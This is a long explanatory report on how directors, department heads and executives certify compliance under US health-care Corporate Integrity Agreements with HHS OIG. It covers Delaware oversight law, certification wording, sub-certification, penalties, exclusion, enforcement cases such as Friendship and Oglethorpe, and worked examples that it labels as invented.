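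In its 1996 Caremark opinion, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a system, would show the lack of good faith that a plaintiff must prove to hold directors liable. The court did not find that Caremark's directors had failed in this way. It also accepted that no sensible system could rule out every violation.

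Delaware's Supreme Court later placed the duty of oversight within the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). This matters because a company's charter may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The court also confirmed that directors can breach the duty by never setting up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), it allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular process for hearing about it and no schedule for discussing it.

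A CIA requires more of directors than Delaware law does. They must state in writing to a government agency every year that the compliance programme is effective, whereas a Delaware court asks, after something has gone wrong, whether they made a good-faith attempt to oversee compliance.

The process behind the resolution is valuable to directors who are sued. A board that meets quarterly, hears from the Compliance Officer, takes training and responds to an expert's report has the kind of system that Blue Bell's directors allegedly lacked. A shareholder would struggle to claim that such a board had made no attempt at oversight. The 2003 booklet describes courts as reluctant to second-guess directors who followed a careful process, and the file behind the resolution documents that process.

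The same file helps a plaintiff with the other kind of claim, that directors knew of a problem and did nothing. An expert's report shows when the board learned of a weakness, the board's written response shows what it promised to do, and the next resolution shows what the directors signed while that promise was unmet. A director who signed cannot claim to have had no part in the conclusion. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain board records, so they may obtain some of these documents before they sue.

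The plaintiff must still prove bad faith, which is the main difficulty, and a director who signed after a weak inquiry may only have been careless. The signature has the greatest legal effect when the file is very full, which protects a director who acted on it, or nearly empty, which leaves the signed claim of reasonable inquiry unsupported.

Many CIAs bind companies outside Delaware or without shareholders who could sue. HHS OIG and the American Health Lawyers Association say that the state attorney general is the party most likely to act against directors of a non-profit hospital. In such companies, OIG may be the only reader with a practical interest in whether the resolution is true.

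### An invented year

Suppose the clinic with the unsupported scan diagnoses has grown to three sites and signed a CIA that took effect on 1 April 2026. It has five directors, one of them independent. Its first Reporting Period ends on 31 March 2027, and the annual report must reach OIG by 30 May.

The Compliance Expert reports in February 2027 and finds two weaknesses. The clinic checks its employees against the exclusion lists every month but has left out its 12 contractors. Whenever the reviewer is away, staff at one site release scan claims that nobody has matched to the patient's record. The expert reads 50 claims from that site and finds 10 unmatched. The site sends 80 scan claims a month at $300 each, so it may be sending about 16 unmatched claims, worth $4,800, every month.

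The clinic adds the contractors to its checks in March and finds that none is excluded. It also orders a software lock to stop staff from releasing claims early, but the supplier cannot install it until July, so the gap in billing remains on 31 March. The board meets on 20 May to decide what to sign.

The directors could sign the required text without adding anything. They would argue that the programme found both weaknesses, repaired one and has a plan for the other, and that no programme is perfect. They would not be hiding the gap, because the expert's report and their own response go to OIG in the same annual report. But they could not rely on the knowledge qualifier, because all five have read the expert's report. If the site still releases one claim in five unmatched, they would be calling the programme effective while its main safeguard against the clinic's known problem fails every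 week.

The directors can more easily defend signing with an account of the weakness if the clinic has closed the gap by other means. Suppose it sent a second reviewer to the site on 12 April, and the Compliance Officer has since reread 40 claims and found that all of them matched. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The directors could sign and add a paragraph giving the size of the gap, the date of the temporary fix, the result of the test and the date of the permanent repair, so that readers know what they mean by "effective".

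If there is no second reviewer, or the test finds eight unmatched claims out of 40, the board cannot honestly sign and should explain why. Eight out of 40 is 20%, the same rate the expert found in February. The explanation would have to include the steps under way, which might be stopping billing for scans at that site until the lock works, repaying the money for unsupported claims and testing again in August.

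Even if the temporary fix works, the answer could change if the Compliance Officer had known since October that staff were releasing claims early and had left it out of two quarterly reports. The inquiry expressly covers the officer's performance, so the directors would have to ask what else the officer had not told them. The independent director might refuse to sign until someone from outside had checked, and the board could not deliver a resolution without that signature.

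The second resolution is due with the annual report on 30 May 2028. If the supplier misses the July date, the directors will probably learn of it from the Compliance Officer. They will be able to compare the officer's account with the IRO's yearly sample of claims, but the expert's next review is not until the fourth year.

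## Certifications by department heads, the chief executive and the compliance officer

Directors vouch for the compliance programme, and managers must vouch for the conduct of their own departments. The chief executive and the Compliance Officer then certify the annual report as a whole. All of them sign as individuals.

### What a department head certifies

The management certification in HHS OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear consists of four statements in the first person:

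1. The signer has received training on the compliance requirements and responsibilities and understands them.
2. The signer's job includes ensuring that the named department complies with federal programme requirements, the CIA and the company's own policies.
3. To the best of the signer's knowledge, the department complies with federal programme requirements and the CIA.
4. The signer understands that the company and the United States receive the certification and rely on it.

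The knowledge qualifier limits only the statement that the department complies. That statement covers all applicable requirements and makes no allowance for small or rare errors, so one claim with the wrong billing code would contradict it. A large billing department will almost always have made some mistake during the year, which means its head can sign without comment only if he or she doesn't know of any that remain uncorrected.

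The certification mentions company policies in describing the signer's job but leaves them out of the statement about compliance. This matters little for policies that the CIA itself requires, because the company must enforce those. But a manager can truthfully sign while staff ignore other internal rules.

The agreement also requires managers to prepare by monitoring compliance in their departments and drawing on sources within their area of responsibility, such as departmental metrics, conversations with employees and what they learn from doing the job. The text that department heads sign does not include these duties or any statement that they looked at anything, whereas directors state that the board made a reasonable inquiry.

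### How the signers are chosen

The CIA lists the positions whose holders must certify. The 2026 template also lets OIG add others, with no criteria for its choice. HHS OIG's agreement with Family Health Care Associates, like Modern Nuclear's, names only two positions, the managing member and the director of operations. The company sends OIG an updated list of signers every year.

Other agreements name more people. A December 2025 agreement with Bethany Medical Center names three: the chief operating officer, the director of operations and the vice president (HHS OIG, 2025). An agreement with a provider called CHC FLA names six people who had to sign: the chief executive, the heads of finance, operations, clinical care and marketing, and the director of human resources (HHS OIG, 2022).

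The drug company Novartis had to name at least ten certifying managers under its 2020 agreement with HHS OIG. They were the heads of its US pharmaceutical and oncology businesses, the executive director of its patient assistance programmes, the US head of business planning and analysis, the US lead of its services company, four senior vice presidents at its subsidiary AveXis (for business, medical affairs, regulation and finance), and the US general manager of another subsidiary, Advanced Accelerator Applications. An earlier agreement with Novartis's pharmaceutical subsidiary (HHS OIG, 2015) covered whole groups of people, including the vice presidents of commercial functions such as sales and marketing.

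The number of signers affects how much each of them can know. When there are ten, a signer may run the business that he or she certifies. When only the president and the chief executive sign, each presumably certifies all or a large part of the company and relies on subordinates who don't certify anything. Modern Nuclear's billing manager, if it has one, would certify only if OIG added that person to the list of signers.

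### What the chief executive and the Compliance Officer certify

The chief executive and the Compliance Officer each make the annual-report certification, which covers the whole company. Its clauses vary with the alleged misconduct. The table compares the 2026 agreements with two older texts. One is the model certification for chief executives in *Corporate Integrity Agreement Developments*, a 2018 conference presentation by Caucci, a lawyer at OIG. The other is from the Novartis agreement, where the president signed instead of a chief executive.

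| What the signer certifies | Limited by the signer's knowledge | OIG's 2018 model | Novartis, 2020 | Family Health Care Associates, 2026 | Modern Nuclear, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has implemented the CIA and complies with it, except as the report describes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has procedures reasonably designed to keep its financial arrangements within the kickback law | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
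| The company has met the CIA's requirements for new and renewed arrangements | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawyers reviewed the company's patient assistance and its donations to patient charities and found that they complied | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The IRO received complete and accurate documents | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The signer reviewed the report, made reasonable inquiry about its content and believes that it is accurate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
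| The signer understands that the United States relies on the certification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chief executive certifies that the company complies with the CIA, which is a narrower claim than compliance with federal programme rules. A company could comply with the CIA by running its compliance programme, submitting to reviews and reporting problems, even in a year when one of its departments billed Medicare wrongly. So only the managers state outright that a part of the company follows federal programme rules. At Modern Nuclear the chief executive makes that statement only because he is also a Certifying Covered Person.

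The clause about inquiry is the hardest for a signer who has done no work, because the knowledge qualifier does not apply to whether the signer read the report and asked about its content. The rest of the clause depends on belief, so a chief executive who investigated properly but was deceived has still told the truth.

The clause about the IRO's documents, which neither of the older texts contains, protects the outside review. If Modern Nuclear left some arrangements out of its tracking system, the IRO might be unable to sample them, and its report could look clean. The clause makes two named people accountable for the completeness of what the company handed over.

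The Compliance Officer and the chief executive make identical statements from different positions. The Compliance Officer sees departments such as billing only from outside. The chief executive can question the department heads directly, but has more to lose from a bad answer. Each must make an inquiry, and neither text lets a signer substitute the other's inquiry for their own.

OIG can also require a particular person to certify. At Family Health Care Associates, Gina Good, a party to both the CIA and the settlement with the United States, signs the annual-report certification alongside the chief executive and the Compliance Officer. She does not have to certify the implementation report.

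### Exceptions and refusals

Under the 2026 template, a manager who knows of a problem can sign the certification and list the exceptions in writing below it. A manager who cannot sign even with exceptions must explain why in writing. Unlike a board that cannot adopt its resolution, the manager does not have to describe steps to fix the problem.

The agreement does not set a form for exceptions. A manager decides which problems to mention and how much detail to give, and need not state the number of claims or the amount of money involved. An exception such as "minor billing errors, now under review" would satisfy the text but would tell OIG almost nothing.

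Managers may also have reasons to leave an exception out. The company must consider compliance with its policies when it evaluates every Covered Person's performance, so a manager who lists a failure may worsen his or her own evaluation. The ban on retaliation covers people who use the disclosure programme, and it does not clearly protect a manager who writes an exception on a certification.

The chief executive and the Compliance Officer have less flexibility. They can describe a breach of the CIA in the report and then truthfully certify compliance "except as otherwise described". That exception is in the clause on CIA compliance, and the clause on the IRO's documents has no equivalent. If the chief executive knows that the company withheld contracts from the IRO, no wording in the agreement would make the certification true. The sensible course would be to hand over the contracts before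 signing. The IRO must then describe in its report any documents it received after finishing its initial review, so OIG would learn that they had arrived late.

### What changed in the managers' wording

The managers' certification in the Novartis agreement has the same wording as the one in Caucci's presentation, except that Novartis's managers also certified compliance with the rules of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. The wording in the 2026 template differs in several places.

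| Part of the management certification | Novartis, 2020 | Modern Nuclear, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On the requirements as they relate to the named department, which the signer supervises | On the requirements in general |
| Responsibility | The signer's job includes ensuring the department's compliance | The same |
| The signer's own actions | The signer has "taken steps to promote such compliance" | No statement |
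| Compliance | To the best of the signer's knowledge | The same |
| Who relies on the statement | The United States | The company and the United States |
| How the signer prepares | The company writes a process for signers to follow | The signer draws on sources within his or her area |
| What a signer does about a known problem | Explains in writing why he or she cannot certify | Lists exceptions, or explains in writing why he or she cannot certify |

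The option to list exceptions is an improvement because a manager who knows of one uncorrected error can now sign and disclose it. Under the older text, the manager could either refuse to certify the whole department, which might seem out of proportion, or sign and hope that nobody would call the error a breach.

When OIG dropped the statement about taking steps, the certification lost its only sentence about what the signer had done to keep the department compliant. The knowledge qualifier did not cover that sentence, and a manager who had done nothing all year could not truthfully sign it. In the 2026 text, the manager accepts responsibility for compliance without claiming to have acted on it. Arnold & Porter did not include this change among the seven it highlighted in the new template, which is understandable, since the new duties to monitor the department and draw on sources seem to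 replace the old sentence. But neglecting those duties does not make the manager's certification false.

Naming the company as a reader is also new. It lets the chief executive rely partly on the managers' certifications when making his or her own, and it would make it harder for a manager to claim later that the form was only for the government. Employment law and the manager's contract would determine whether the company could use the certification against a manager who misled it.

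### Sub-certification

A senior manager at a large company cannot watch every team, so some companies ask lower-level managers to sign certifications first. In a sub-certification, a team leader states to the department head that the team complies, or lists where it does not. The department head uses these statements to decide what to sign.

HHS OIG's agreement with Novartis required the company to write a process for its signers within 120 days. The process could, for example, specify the reports they had to review, the assessments they had to complete and the sub-certifications they had to obtain. Modern Nuclear's agreement does not require a written process. A company on the 2026 template can still collect sub-certifications, which would count as a source within the manager's area, but it may also let each manager choose what to look at.

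Sub-certifications mainly change what the senior signer knows. Suppose five team leaders report to a billing head. Four sign without comment, and the fifth writes that her team has found duplicate claims and has not refunded them. The billing head now knows about the duplicates and can no longer certify compliance without listing them. The document also proves when the head found out.

If all five team leaders sign without comment, the department head has a reasonable basis for believing that the department complies, unless other evidence suggests otherwise. But each team leader may have signed only to the best of their knowledge. If a clerk knows of the duplicates and has not told a team leader, everyone from the team leader to the chief executive can sign in good faith and still be wrong. Adding more layers of signatures does not solve that problem unless someone checks the claims.

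Sub-certifications do not reduce the department head's responsibility, because he or she still states that ensuring compliance is part of the job. The sub-certifiers answer to the company, and their statements need not go to OIG, although OIG could ask to see them under its right to inspect the company's records.

### A billing head who knows about the refund

An invented case shows how the four statements work. A medical practice under a CIA sends Medicare 5,000 claims a year for one type of visit, at $120 each. OIG has designated its billing head as a Certifying Covered Person. Internal audit checks a random sample of 100 claims and finds six that Medicare should not have paid. The practice confirms the result on 10 February 2027. Federal law generally gives a company 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it, so the $720 is due by 11 April. On 10 May, the billing head is about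 to sign her certification and knows that the practice has not returned the money.

Her statement about training is that she has taken the course and understands the requirements, so it is false if she believes that refunds can wait until the end of the year.

Her statement about responsibility is true despite the unpaid refund, and it weakens one excuse. Finance may send the money, and she might blame finance for the delay. But the wrong claims came from billing, and her job includes making sure that billing complies.

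She cannot truthfully make the statement about compliance without an exception. The refund is a month overdue and she knows it, so the knowledge qualifier does not help her. If she had signed on 20 March, with the refund scheduled for the following week, she could have argued that the department was correcting its errors within the time the law allows. Even then an exception would have been safer, because the sample pointed to many more errors than the six.

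The company and the United States do rely on her, as stated, so she cannot treat the form as a formality.

The content of her exception matters as much as the decision to include one. If she reports only six errors and $720, the report is accurate, but the reader may think the problem is trivial. Six errors in a sample of 100 suggest about 300 in the year's 5,000 claims, worth $36,000. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, or roughly $13,000 to $76,000. A useful exception would give the sample's size and result, the overdue date, the reason for the delay, and the plan for finding and repaying the rest.

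Her exception then goes into the annual report. The chief executive and the Compliance Officer must review the report, so they will see the exception. If the unpaid refund also breaches the CIA, they can rely on the words "except as otherwise described". If she leaves the exception out, OIG may still find the problem, because the report must summarise every internal audit of federal claims, with its findings and any refunds, and separately list other overpayments that the company has refunded. A careful reader would see six errors in the audit summary and no matching repayment.

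The Justice Department made allegations of this kind in a lawsuit against Oglethorpe, a psychiatric hospital operator that signed a CIA in January 2021. It alleged that the company and three individuals had failed to return overpayments identified by claims reviews they had ordered. According to Business Observer's *Tampa psychiatric hospital operator, execs to pay $32M in Medicare fraud settlement*, Oglethorpe's own consultants had found the overpayments, and a former chief fiscal officer was among the four ex-employees who brought the whistleblower suit.

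### A billing head who never asked

Now suppose a different person runs billing at the same practice. In February, internal audit emails him that the sample results are ready. He is busy, or suspects bad news, and never opens the file. He takes his training, speaks to his staff about other matters, and signs the certification on 10 May without listing any exceptions.

His statements about training, responsibility and reliance are as true as hers. The one about compliance is harder to judge. If "knowledge" means only what he actually knows, it is true, because he does not know about the six errors. The more careful billing head has to disclose a failure that may count against her, while he certifies the same department, with the same unpaid refund, and discloses no failures.

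The agreement does not define knowledge. The False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and OIG could argue that the same standard applies to the certification. The email would be OIG's best evidence, since it shows that the department head could easily have found the answer. A head who had never heard of the sample would be in a much better position if he had monitored the department in other ways.

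The head who ignored the email has probably also failed to meet a duty that appears in the agreement but not in the text he signed. The agreement requires him to draw on obvious sources within his area, and an audit of his own department's claims is one. Such a failure is a breach of the CIA by the company. It is easier to prove than a lie, but it does not make his signed statement false.

The older wording would not have reliably caught the billing head either, because he could cite a staff meeting about coding and claim that he had taken steps to promote compliance. A written process like the one Novartis had to adopt would work better if it required him to read every audit of the department before signing. He would then have to open the file or skip a required step, and anyone checking the process could see which he had done.

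The chief executive and the Compliance Officer cannot avoid knowledge so easily, because they state that they made a reasonable inquiry. The audit summary in the annual report should list the six errors, while the billing certification in the same report lists no exceptions. A careful reviewer will notice the mismatch and ask the billing head about it. If the chief executive and the Compliance Officer notice it and sign without asking, they will have trouble defending their statement that they inquired.

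## What happens when a statement is missing or false

A billing head who leaves an overdue refund out of her certification makes a false statement in her own name, but the CIA's penalty falls on her employer. Any personal liability she faces comes from laws that apply to anyone who deals with the government. The public record contains much more about the company's risks than about the signer's.

### What OIG can charge the company

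Under a CIA, OIG can demand stipulated penalties, whose amounts the parties agree on in advance. Under OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear, the company can owe up to $2,500 for each day it fails to comply with any of 15 listed sections, which cover almost all its duties. It can also owe up to $50,000 for each false certification or other false statement made to OIG on its behalf.

These amounts have not risen for at least a decade. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Friendship Home Healthcare, Inc., et al* (2020), an agreement with Friendship, a group of home nursing companies in Tennessee, took effect in June 2015 and set penalties of $2,500 a day for most breaches and $50,000 for a false certification. The agreement's penalty list had separate entries for the board's compliance obligations and the management certifications. The 2026 list covers both under one heading, the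 structure and oversight of the compliance programme, and adds "up to", which expressly lets OIG ask for less.

Suppose Modern Nuclear's first annual report reaches OIG on its due date, 8 June 2027, without the board's resolution, and the resolution follows on 9 July. At the maximum rate, the penalty for 30 days of failure would be $75,000. The penalty for a false resolution delivered on time would be at most $50,000. Under the contract's penalties alone, a missing resolution can therefore cost more than a false one once it is more than 20 days late.

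A board that cannot sign the resolution should owe no penalty if it explains why in writing, because the agreement provides for that explanation. This is slightly uncertain because the required contents of the annual report include the resolution but not the explanation. Still, it would make little sense for OIG to fine a board for an honest explanation that the agreement allows, and OIG has not published a case in which it did.

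The agreement does not specify how to count false statements. If the billing head omits the refund, and the chief executive and the Compliance Officer notice the omission and sign without asking, OIG could allege three false certifications and demand up to $150,000. The company might reply that the two officers made one statement between them because they signed the same words.

The penalty clause does not mention intent, so an honest mistake can cost the company money. This mainly affects claims made without a knowledge qualifier, such as a manager's claim to have taken the training.

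A person who signs a statement owes stipulated penalties under the agreement only if he or she is also a party to it, as the owners of small companies sometimes are.

### Demand letter, hearing and appeal

OIG first sends a demand letter stating what the company failed to do and how much it owes. The company has 20 days from the date of the letter to pay or request a hearing before an administrative law judge who works for HHS.

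The judge decides only whether the company complied fully and on time and, if not, how long the noncompliance lasted. The company must prove that it complied. Neither side may demand documents from the other. This hurts the company more, because a separate clause lets OIG inspect the company's records and visit its premises unannounced.

These rules fit missed duties better than false statements. A company accused of a false certification might have to prove that the statement was true, but it could argue that OIG must prove the statement false, because the agreement gives OIG the burden on issues not assigned to the company.

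Either side can appeal to the Departmental Appeals Board, which is also part of HHS. The company agrees in advance not to take the dispute to court afterwards.

The process for exclusion is similar. OIG notifies the company that it has committed a material breach, and the company has 20 days to submit information in its defence. If OIG is not persuaded, it sends an exclusion letter, and the exclusion starts 20 days later unless the company requests a hearing. An exclusion can last up to five years for each material breach, and the company must apply to be readmitted when it ends.

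If the judge sides with OIG, the exclusion starts 20 days after the ruling, even if the company appeals. A company that wins its appeal is reinstated as of the date the exclusion began, but one that depends on Medicare may have closed by then.

The 2026 template also narrows a company's defence against exclusion. In the Friendship dispute, OIG accepted that steps to cure a breach could matter in an exclusion case, though not in a penalty case. Modern Nuclear's agreement limits an exclusion hearing to whether the company was in material breach, so a company that had corrected a false certification could ask only OIG, not the judge, for leniency.

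### Which failures can lead to exclusion

The 2026 template lists a false certification or statement as a material breach, so OIG can move towards exclusion over one false statement without first demanding a penalty.

The list of material breaches includes breaches of the sections on the Compliance Officer, financial arrangements, the IRO, reportable events and reports to OIG, but not of the sections on the board or management certifications. OIG can still treat a missing board resolution as a material breach, because the annual report must include the resolution and a breach of the reporting section is material. It can also demand a stipulated penalty first, after which any further failure to meet the same requirement is a material breach. The same two routes apply to a missing management certification.

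The omission has more effect on duties that the annual report does not record. The report must give the dates of the Compliance Committee's meetings and of the Compliance Officer's reports to the board, but not the dates of the board's own meetings. If the directors never met, OIG would have to demand a penalty before it could exclude the company for that failure. OIG could exclude the company sooner if those directors had signed the resolution, because a board that never met would struggle to show that it made a reasonable inquiry.

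### What OIG has punished

HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* lists 41 actions for breach from March 2013 to January 2021. They cover CIAs as well as integrity agreements, a similar contract that OIG uses mainly for individual practitioners and small practices. In 31 actions, the company or doctor paid a penalty. Seven were exclusions, two were demands that OIG did not collect, and one was an appeal ruling.

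The 31 payments total about $4.97 million, of which the hospital and nursing company Kindred Healthcare paid $3.07 million in 2016. The median payment was $20,000, equal to eight days at $2,500 a day.

The table shows how many of the 41 entries mention each kind of failure. An entry can appear in several rows. Kindred's entry gives no reason.

| Failure | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing reports to OIG | 13 | Tri-County Ambulance, excluded in 2019 |
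| Hiring or paying an outside reviewer | 9 | Point Loma, $25,000 |
| Controls over financial arrangements | 9 | DaVita, $450,000 |
| Overpayments not returned | 7 | La Fuente Ocular Prosthetics, excluded in 2018 |
| Checks against the exclusion lists | 6 | OSD Management, $35,000 |
| Training | 5 | Broward Health, $690,000 for this and other failures |
| Events not reported to OIG | 4 | eClinicalWorks, $132,500 |
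| Reports to the board or committee meetings | 2 | Cornerstone Healthcare Services, $15,000 |
| False certifications | 2 | Kalispell Regional Healthcare, $65,000 for this and late training |
| Missing board resolution or management certification | 0 | None |

OIG can tell that a report is late without investigating, but to find a false certification it has to check the statement against other evidence. The low count may therefore mean that signers rarely lie, that OIG rarely catches them, or that it charges the underlying failure instead. The count would also leave out companies that admitted their failures in the annual report, because their certifications would be true.

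Kalispell, a Montana health system, failed to train six of its board members within 90 days of the CIA's start and falsely certified that it complied with all of the CIA's requirements. OIG does not say how much of the $65,000 penalty was for the certification. OIG could check the false statement against names and dates. It has not published a penalty against a board for wrongly concluding that its compliance programme was effective.

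Church Street Health Management, which ran the Small Smiles dental clinics, is the only excluded company on the list whose entry mentions false certifications. OIG sent it two notices of material breach. The December 2013 notice cited failures to implement policies, report quality-of-care problems, keep a disclosure log, hire regional dental directors and refund overpayments. The January 2014 notice repeated several of these and also cited training failures and the submission of false employee certifications about compliance. OIG issued the notice of exclusion on 7 March 2014.

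It is not clear whose statements were false. HHS-OIG refers to employees, while Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) attributes them to the chief compliance officer. Either way, the company had so many other breaches that its exclusion is weak evidence of what OIG would do over a false certification alone.

### Fines for silence inside the company

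Two penalties concern the information directors rely on when they sign. In 2018 Cornerstone Healthcare Services, a nursing home operator, paid $15,000 because its Compliance Officer had not reported directly to the governing body in either of the first two quarters of that year. Pediatric Services of America paid $22,500 because its Compliance Officer had not reported to the board in the first quarter of 2017 and its Compliance Committee had not met at least quarterly that year.

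At $2,500 a day, those sums represent six and nine days of failure, although the reports and meetings were missing for whole quarters. OIG evidently charged far less than the daily rate would have allowed. A few months later, Cornerstone paid $22,500 for failing to pay two invoices from its outside quality monitor, more than it had paid for failing to give its governing body two compliance reports.

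Small practices have also received lenient treatment. The Florida physician Steven Chun paid three penalties in less than a year, for $8,050, $4,000 and $20,000. The largest, about $330 a day, was for an annual report that arrived 61 days late. He does not appear among the exclusions.

OIG was much less patient with companies that ignored it. In five of the seven exclusions, the company or its owners had failed to pay a stipulated penalty. Tri-County Ambulance did not submit its annual report, did not pay the $25,000 that OIG then demanded and did not request a hearing. OIG excluded it less than five months after the demand. Almost the same thing happened to Charter Home Health in 2020, when OIG demanded $280,500. No company on the list contested its exclusion before a judge.

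### After January 2021

HHS-OIG added only five entries to the list between February 2021 and the end of 2025. It excluded Shreveport Prosthetics in September 2021 and added nothing more until April 2025. That year it recorded payments of $74,000 by the doctor Charles Nevels, $1,600 by Connex Family Services and $7,500 by Tri-Med Family Care, along with a judge's ruling against another doctor, Azizulah Kamali. In August 2026, the list showed no newer penalty or exclusion for breach.

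None of the five involved a company with a full CIA. With 15 or more new agreements a year, at least 75 CIAs were probably in force at any time. OIG's list includes no stipulated penalty paid by any of those companies in more than five years.

However, the list is not a complete record of enforcement. In August 2026, it did not include the psychiatric hospital operator Oglethorpe, which had agreed a year earlier to be excluded from federal health care programs. OIG may also settle some breaches by letter without publishing anything.

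Few companies have appealed, and those that did usually lost. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Anicia Villafria, M.D., Ramon Villafria, M.D., and Villafria Family Practice* (2006), a judge upheld a $5,000 penalty against a family practice that had gone 20 days without a compliance contact. In the Board's *Azizulah Kamali, M.D., v. The Inspector General* (2025), Kamali lost over $22,000 for failing to meet his annual reporting duties. But when the nursing home chain Foundation Health Services appealed a $25,000 demand over its failure to hire a quality monitor, OIG withdrew the demand after the chain hired one and agreed to a two-month extension of its CIA.

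### How Friendship came to owe $1,322,500

The Friendship case provides the fullest public account of how the penalties work. The companies and their two owners, Theophilus and Grace Egbujor, paid $6.5 million to settle allegations that they billed for care by unauthorised staff and used false documents. They then signed a CIA that required them to repay any overpayment within 30 days after the IRO identified it.

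The IRO's first review was late because Friendship had trouble finding a qualified reviewer. In the second, the IRO rejected 98% of the Medicare claims and 51% of the Medicaid claims it examined, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Friendship Home Healthcare, Inc., et. al* (2019). Friendship repaid nothing, and on 19 November 2018 OIG demanded stipulated penalties.

| Year reviewed | Overpayment | Repayment due | Days late on 19 November 2018 | Penalty at $2,500 a day |
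|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 to May 2016 | $235,019.91 | 30 December 2017 | 324 | $810,000 |
| June 2016 to May 2017 | $292,235.77 | 5 April 2018 | 228 | $570,000 |
| June 2017 to May 2018 | $1,403,627 | 14 November 2018 | 5 | $12,500 |
| Total | $1,930,882.68 | | 557 | $1,392,500 |

OIG asked for $1,322,500, which is $70,000 (28 days of penalties) less than the maximum. Neither ruling explains the reduction. Because the penalty depends on time, not on the amount owed, the smallest overpayment led to the largest penalty.

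Friendship argued that it only had to "establish and implement" a plan for repayment, and that it had done so by looking for a buyer for the business. The judge and the appeals board rejected this. The agreement required repayment itself, separately from repayment policies, and the board held that intending to do something is not the same as doing it. The judge added that the agreement did not excuse a company that could not afford to repay.

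Friendship also argued that it had committed one continuing failure, so the three penalty periods should not overlap. On that view, it owed at most $810,000, for 324 days. The appeals board disagreed because each yearly review had created a new debt with its own due date. If only one penalty could run at a time, a company that had already missed one repayment would lose nothing more by missing the next.

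The same reasoning could apply to missing statements. If a company left out its board's resolution and two managers' certifications for 30 days, OIG could claim three penalties at once, up to $225,000. A company on the 2026 template would have a better counterargument than Friendship had, because its agreement sets the daily penalty by section and all three statements are in the same section.

The Egbujors did not pay after losing the appeal on 1 June 2020. OIG sent a notice of material breach in August and excluded them for five years from 20 January 2021. This was more than two years after the demand letter and three years after the first missed repayment. The judge described OIG's earlier conduct towards Friendship as "extreme forbearance".

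### What the signer risks personally

Section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency, even if the statement is not under oath. Prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the statement was false and that it could have influenced the agency. The maximum sentence is generally five years in prison.

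The certifications make part of that proof easier because each signer acknowledges that the United States relies on them. The board's resolution contains no such acknowledgment, although directors would struggle to claim they didn't know who would read it.

A billing head who knows that a refund is overdue and signs without noting an exception is easier to prosecute than one who never opened the audit email, because she knows her statement is false. Criminal courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, but someone who was merely too busy to read the email doesn't meet that test. The criminal charges that followed Tenet's kickback case included false certifications under a CIA, so prosecutors have been willing to rely on these documents.

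The False Claims Act covers more conduct because it treats even reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, can sue individuals as well as companies and recover three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each violation. The Act also covers false statements made to avoid paying money owed to the government. In *Matheny v. Medco Health Solutions* (2012), two whistleblowers accused a medical supplier of concealing overpayments that it had to return under a CIA, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit allowed part of their suit to proceed.

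A false certification that does not conceal a debt is harder to fit into the False Claims Act. The government might argue that OIG would have excluded the company if it had known the truth, so Medicare should not have paid any of the company's later claims. The Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) makes that argument difficult, because a false statement must be material to the decision to pay. If the government pays a claim while knowing that the company broke a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. A defendant could point out that OIG has usually answered breaches with modest penalties while Medicare kept paying. Unpaid stipulated penalties are also a weak basis for a suit, because the agreement says that OIG "may" assess them, and a company can argue that it owes nothing until OIG does.

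Excluding an individual requires less proof. Section 1128(b)(15) of the Social Security Act, which CMS can now also use, lets HHS exclude an officer or managing employee of an excluded company without showing that the person knew of the misconduct. An owner can be excluded only if he or she knew or should have known of it. A chief executive who signed in good faith could therefore lose the right to work in federally funded health care if someone else's false certification led to the company's exclusion. The provision mostly does not cover outside directors who do not help run the business.

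OIG's list includes owners excluded along with their companies, as in the cases of Charter Home Health and physical therapist Todd Roberts. HHS can also exclude an individual for false claims even when there is no CIA. In 2011 a judge upheld an eight-year exclusion of Michael Dinkel, the owner and president of a diagnostic imaging company (National Law Review, *ALJ Upholds OIG’s Eight-Year Exclusion of Company Owner*, 2011).

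### Oglethorpe

Oglethorpe, based in Tampa, ran psychiatric hospitals and addiction treatment centres in Florida, Louisiana and Ohio. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Oglethorpe, Inc*, the company and three of its Ohio facilities first settled with the government for $10.25 million over allegations that they had given patients free long-distance transport and admitted people who did not need inpatient psychiatric care. The company signed a CIA on 28 January 2021. It had to retain an IRO for five years to review its Medicare and Medicaid claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Ohio Treatment Facilities and Corporate Parent Agree to Pay $10.25 Million*.

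In the later suit, the government accused Oglethorpe and three of its executives of keeping overpayments that the company's own consultants had identified in 2021 and 2022. The payments were for patients at its Ohio facilities who did not qualify for inpatient care. The executives were Robert Cohen, the founder and principal owner; John Picciano, the chief executive; and James O'Shea, the chief operating officer.

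Whitney Treloar, a registered nurse, filed the suit in May 2022. By the end of the case, a former regional director of operations, a former director of financial operations and the former chief fiscal officer had joined her. The Department of Justice joined part of the suit in February 2026.

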